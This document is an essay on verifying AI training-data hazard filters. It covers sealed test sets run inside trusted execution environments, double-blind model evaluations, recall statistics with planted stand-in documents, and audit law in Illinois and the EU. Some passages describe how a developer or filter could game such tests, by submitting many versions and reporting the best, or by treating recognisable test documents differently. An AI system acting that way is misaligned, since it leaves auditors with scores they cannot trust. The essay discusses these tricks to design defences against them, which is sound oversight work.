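The enclave hardly affected the scores. Accuracy was higher on the graphics processor because the model ran there at 16-bit precision with a longer context. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for ordinary cores outside an enclave. Based on the numbers in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support attestation.

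A filter test would take much less computing time than this because the classifier is small and only reads text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took 2,900 H100 hours, and its second stage processed about 34.5 million flagged documents. If the second stage accounted for all of that time, it would process 1,000 sealed documents in about five minutes on one H100.

As with Proof-of-Guardrail, users have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' TEEs so that each party can choose which result to believe, but they note that a single broken TEE is then enough to leak the secrets. That trade-off may be acceptable for a benchmark of news summaries, but it probably isn't for a set of hazardous documents. The custodian of such a set would do better to pick one platform and accept that some verifiers will have doubts about it.

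### A test with real secrets on both sides

In August 2026 Google DeepMind went further and put a commercial model through such a test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had evaluated a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google did not see the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in a protected virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered several hazards, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

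The paper gives no scores, so its value is as evidence that two organisations will entrust real secrets to this kind of system. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public stand-ins, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software, PySyft, coordinated both trials. The model was GPT-2 and the data was five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The people involved spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

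Agreement is hard because each side may want to hide code as well as data. A custodian who can't read the filter's code has to worry that it will copy the sealed documents out of the TEE. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company hide parts of its code if software verifies that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere. This should suit a hazard filter fairly well, since a blocklist and a classifier need only string lookups and arithmetic.

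Google could not fully apply the rule to its own model. Rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so outsiders could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system image to check its measurement, because each build uses private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. The custodian of a hazardous set should insist that somebody other than the developer at least run the cloud and sign and verify the report.

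Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the TEE. Peng and colleagues use the term "verifiable testing" for a proof that a reported metric, such as accuracy or F1, came from a committed model and a declared test set. Such proofs require extra computation and make it harder to keep a sealed test set secret. In their basic form, whoever computes the proof must hold all the inputs, so a developer proving its own filter's score would have to see the documents. If the custodian revealed them after the developer had committed to its filter, the score would be sound, but the set would be useless for later tests and another party would hold the hazardous text.

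### Twelve misses and 300 planted documents

Suppose that the sealed set has 1,000 documents and the filter misses 12. Measured recall is 988 out of 1,000, or 98.8%. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate has limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ that satisfy

$$P(X \ge 12 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 12 \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of misses among 1,000 independent documents. The solutions are 0.62% and 2.09%, so the interval for recall runs from 97.9% to 99.4%.

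If the pass mark is 98% recall, whether this filter passes depends on how the custodian calculates the lower limit. The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval falls just short, but a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the low side, is 98.1%, which is enough. Both methods are reasonable, so the custodian has to specify one in the first step.

Now suppose the custodian plants 300 stand-ins in the raw corpus. The TEE counts how many are present before and after filtering, using a secret list of their hashes, and reports 300 and 0. If the filter misses a share $u$ of such documents, the earlier rule for a test without misses gives

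$$(1-u)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad u \approx 0.0099 .$$

The verifier can claim with 95% confidence that the filter removes at least 99.0% of documents like the stand-ins.

The test measures recall only on documents like the stand-ins. If the custodian wrote them in the style of journal articles, a perfect score would not show that the filter catches hazardous forum posts. The stand-ins must also be harmless yet look hazardous to the filter, which probably makes them easier to catch than a page whose danger is less obvious. If the custodian chose them because the filter flagged them, the result is no evidence of the filter's recall.

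Stand-ins are better at measuring coverage. If they are placed at random, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of the corpus that the filter skipped, as long as the filter catches every stand-in it processes. The attested commitments already cover every record in the declared corpus, so the number of stand-ins present before filtering is more informative. If only 240 of the 300 had reached the filter, about a fifth of the raw documents would have gone missing earlier. The developer might have dropped them or set them aside to add after filtering.

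An unrelated step, such as a filter for badly written text, could also delete the stand-ins. To rule this out, the custodian can plant 300 control documents in the same style on ordinary subjects. If the controls are deleted too, something other than the hazard filter probably deleted them.

The experts' sample then tests whether the sealed set was realistic. If the corpus contains 41,000 hazardous documents, as assumed earlier, the interval for recall implies between about 250 and 860 misses. Suppose the experts read 100,000 of the 375 million retained documents and find three hazardous ones, which would suggest about 11,000 misses. If there were only 860, a sample of that size would contain three or more about once in 600 attempts. Either the filter does much worse on real web text than on the sealed set, or the corpus had far more than 41,000 hazardous documents. Both are reasons not to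 rely on the 98.8% recall estimate.

### Difficulties and partial remedies

A TEE stops a developer from copying the sealed documents, but the developer still learns something about them from every score. Trask and colleagues cite the case of a leading AI developer that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. Choosing the best of several results would also make a filter look better than it is. If a developer submits ten versions that all have a true recall of 98% but miss different documents, each will miss 20 of the 1,000 on average, while the best of the ten will typically miss only 13 or 14. The custodian can limit this problem by logging every attempt, releasing only a pass or a fail, and retiring documents after a few uses. But retiring documents uses up the supply quickly, since a collection of 5,000 hazardous documents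 provides only five completely fresh tests of 1,000.

Sealed documents may also differ from the text in the corpus. Testers can address this by building part of the set from web pages, including pages that no blocklist flagged, and reporting recall separately for each kind of source. If all 12 misses in the example were among 400 web pages, the filter's recall would be 100% on the other 600 documents and 97% on the web pages, with an interval from 94.8% to 98.4%. For a web corpus, the 97% is more relevant than the overall 98.8%.

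A filter could treat test documents differently from the rest, either by design or by accident, for example if the sealed documents all have the same tidy formatting and web pages don't. The custodian can reduce this risk by converting the sealed documents to the corpus's own format and mixing them with ordinary documents from it, which also makes it possible to measure the false-alarm rate. The program around the filter should supply the same information in both runs and keep nothing between them. Schnabl and colleagues start every user session in a fresh virtual machine with empty memory for a similar reason. Reviewers can look for special cases in the filter's code but not in its classifier's weights, so some doubt remains. If a filter does much better on the sealed set than on stand-ins it is unlikely to recognise as tests, reviewers should examine it more closely.

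The sealed set is itself dangerous because it gathers in one place, already sorted by experts, the documents that the developer is trying to keep out of a model. With a TEE, the custodian needn't send readable copies to every developer, but it still has its own copy. The set can be small, since a few hundred documents are enough for a useful bound, and much of it can be proxy material, as in WMDP. The most sensitive documents could stay in a facility that already stores such material, with the TEE inside it. This would also help protect the TEE from physical attacks, which PAL\*M does not defend against.

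Approval also has to expire. If the developer retrains the classifier or moves the threshold, $m_F$ changes and the old score no longer applies. Microsoft's confidential inference service already publishes a similar list of approved versions, covering the model, the software that runs it and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A change of corpus is harder to detect because $m_F$ stays the same. A filter that passed on English web pages could run unaltered on scientific papers in Chinese, and both quotes would still match. The approval should specify the kind of corpus it covers and an end date, and each new corpus should get its own expert sample.

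Even a filter that passes every step may leave the model with the capability. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, trained models on data from which a classifier had removed every image it labeled unsafe. Three other classifiers flagged only 0.1% of the remaining images as unsafe, yet 13% to 23% of the models' outputs were unsafe. The study attributes this to models combining elements of images that are individually safe. Text models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to follow the procedure with an attested test of the trained model, which Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to provide.

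### Who could hold the sealed set

Government institutes are the most natural choice to hold truly hazardous documents. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that state-backed evaluators can bring national-security expertise to their tests in a way others cannot. Singapore's institute has already kept its prompts secret from Google in a double-blind test. Holding the documents safely takes continuing work, and on 1 October 2026 UK AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remains.

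National laboratories have even deeper expertise in some fields and would suit chemical and nuclear material best. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA, which shows that a weapons agency will check a company's labels. For biology, university specialists could label the documents and a laboratory could store them.

Private auditors are probably better suited to running the tests than to storing the most dangerous text. AVERI's arrangement with MLCommons is a useful precedent because one organisation owned the benchmark and another ran the evaluation. The same division would help with hazard filters. A custodian may be slow to admit that its own documents are unrepresentative, so somebody else should choose the experts who read the retained sample. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use sensitive data and intends the results to inform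 voluntary standards, which could eventually specify how to handle a sealed set.

### Whether existing law reaches the filter

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

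The safety framework and audit sections of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, do not mention training-data filters, but they could still cover one indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it mitigates catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons. An independent auditor checks compliance every year. If the framework lists a hazard filter, the auditor has grounds to ask whether it ran, and an attestation would be good evidence that it did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as requiring developers to show that their processes operate as intended.

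It is harder to question whether the filter works under this text. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its mitigations, but the bill sets no standard for recall or any other result. A developer that promised only to run a filter could pass the audit with a poor one. The bill also excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and most of the papers a biology filter removes are public. However, the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to review them at the developer's premises and may forbid copying. A test inside a TEE would fit those conditions well.

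The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the filter itself, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they curated their training data, and gives filtering as an example. Article 92 also lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to it, including source code. Because the article is about access to the model, it is uncertain whether the Commission could demand the filter, a separate program that the developer ran on the data months earlier. The Commission would at least learn from the documentation that the filter exists, but the Act does not require the developer to measure how much hazardous text the filter misses.
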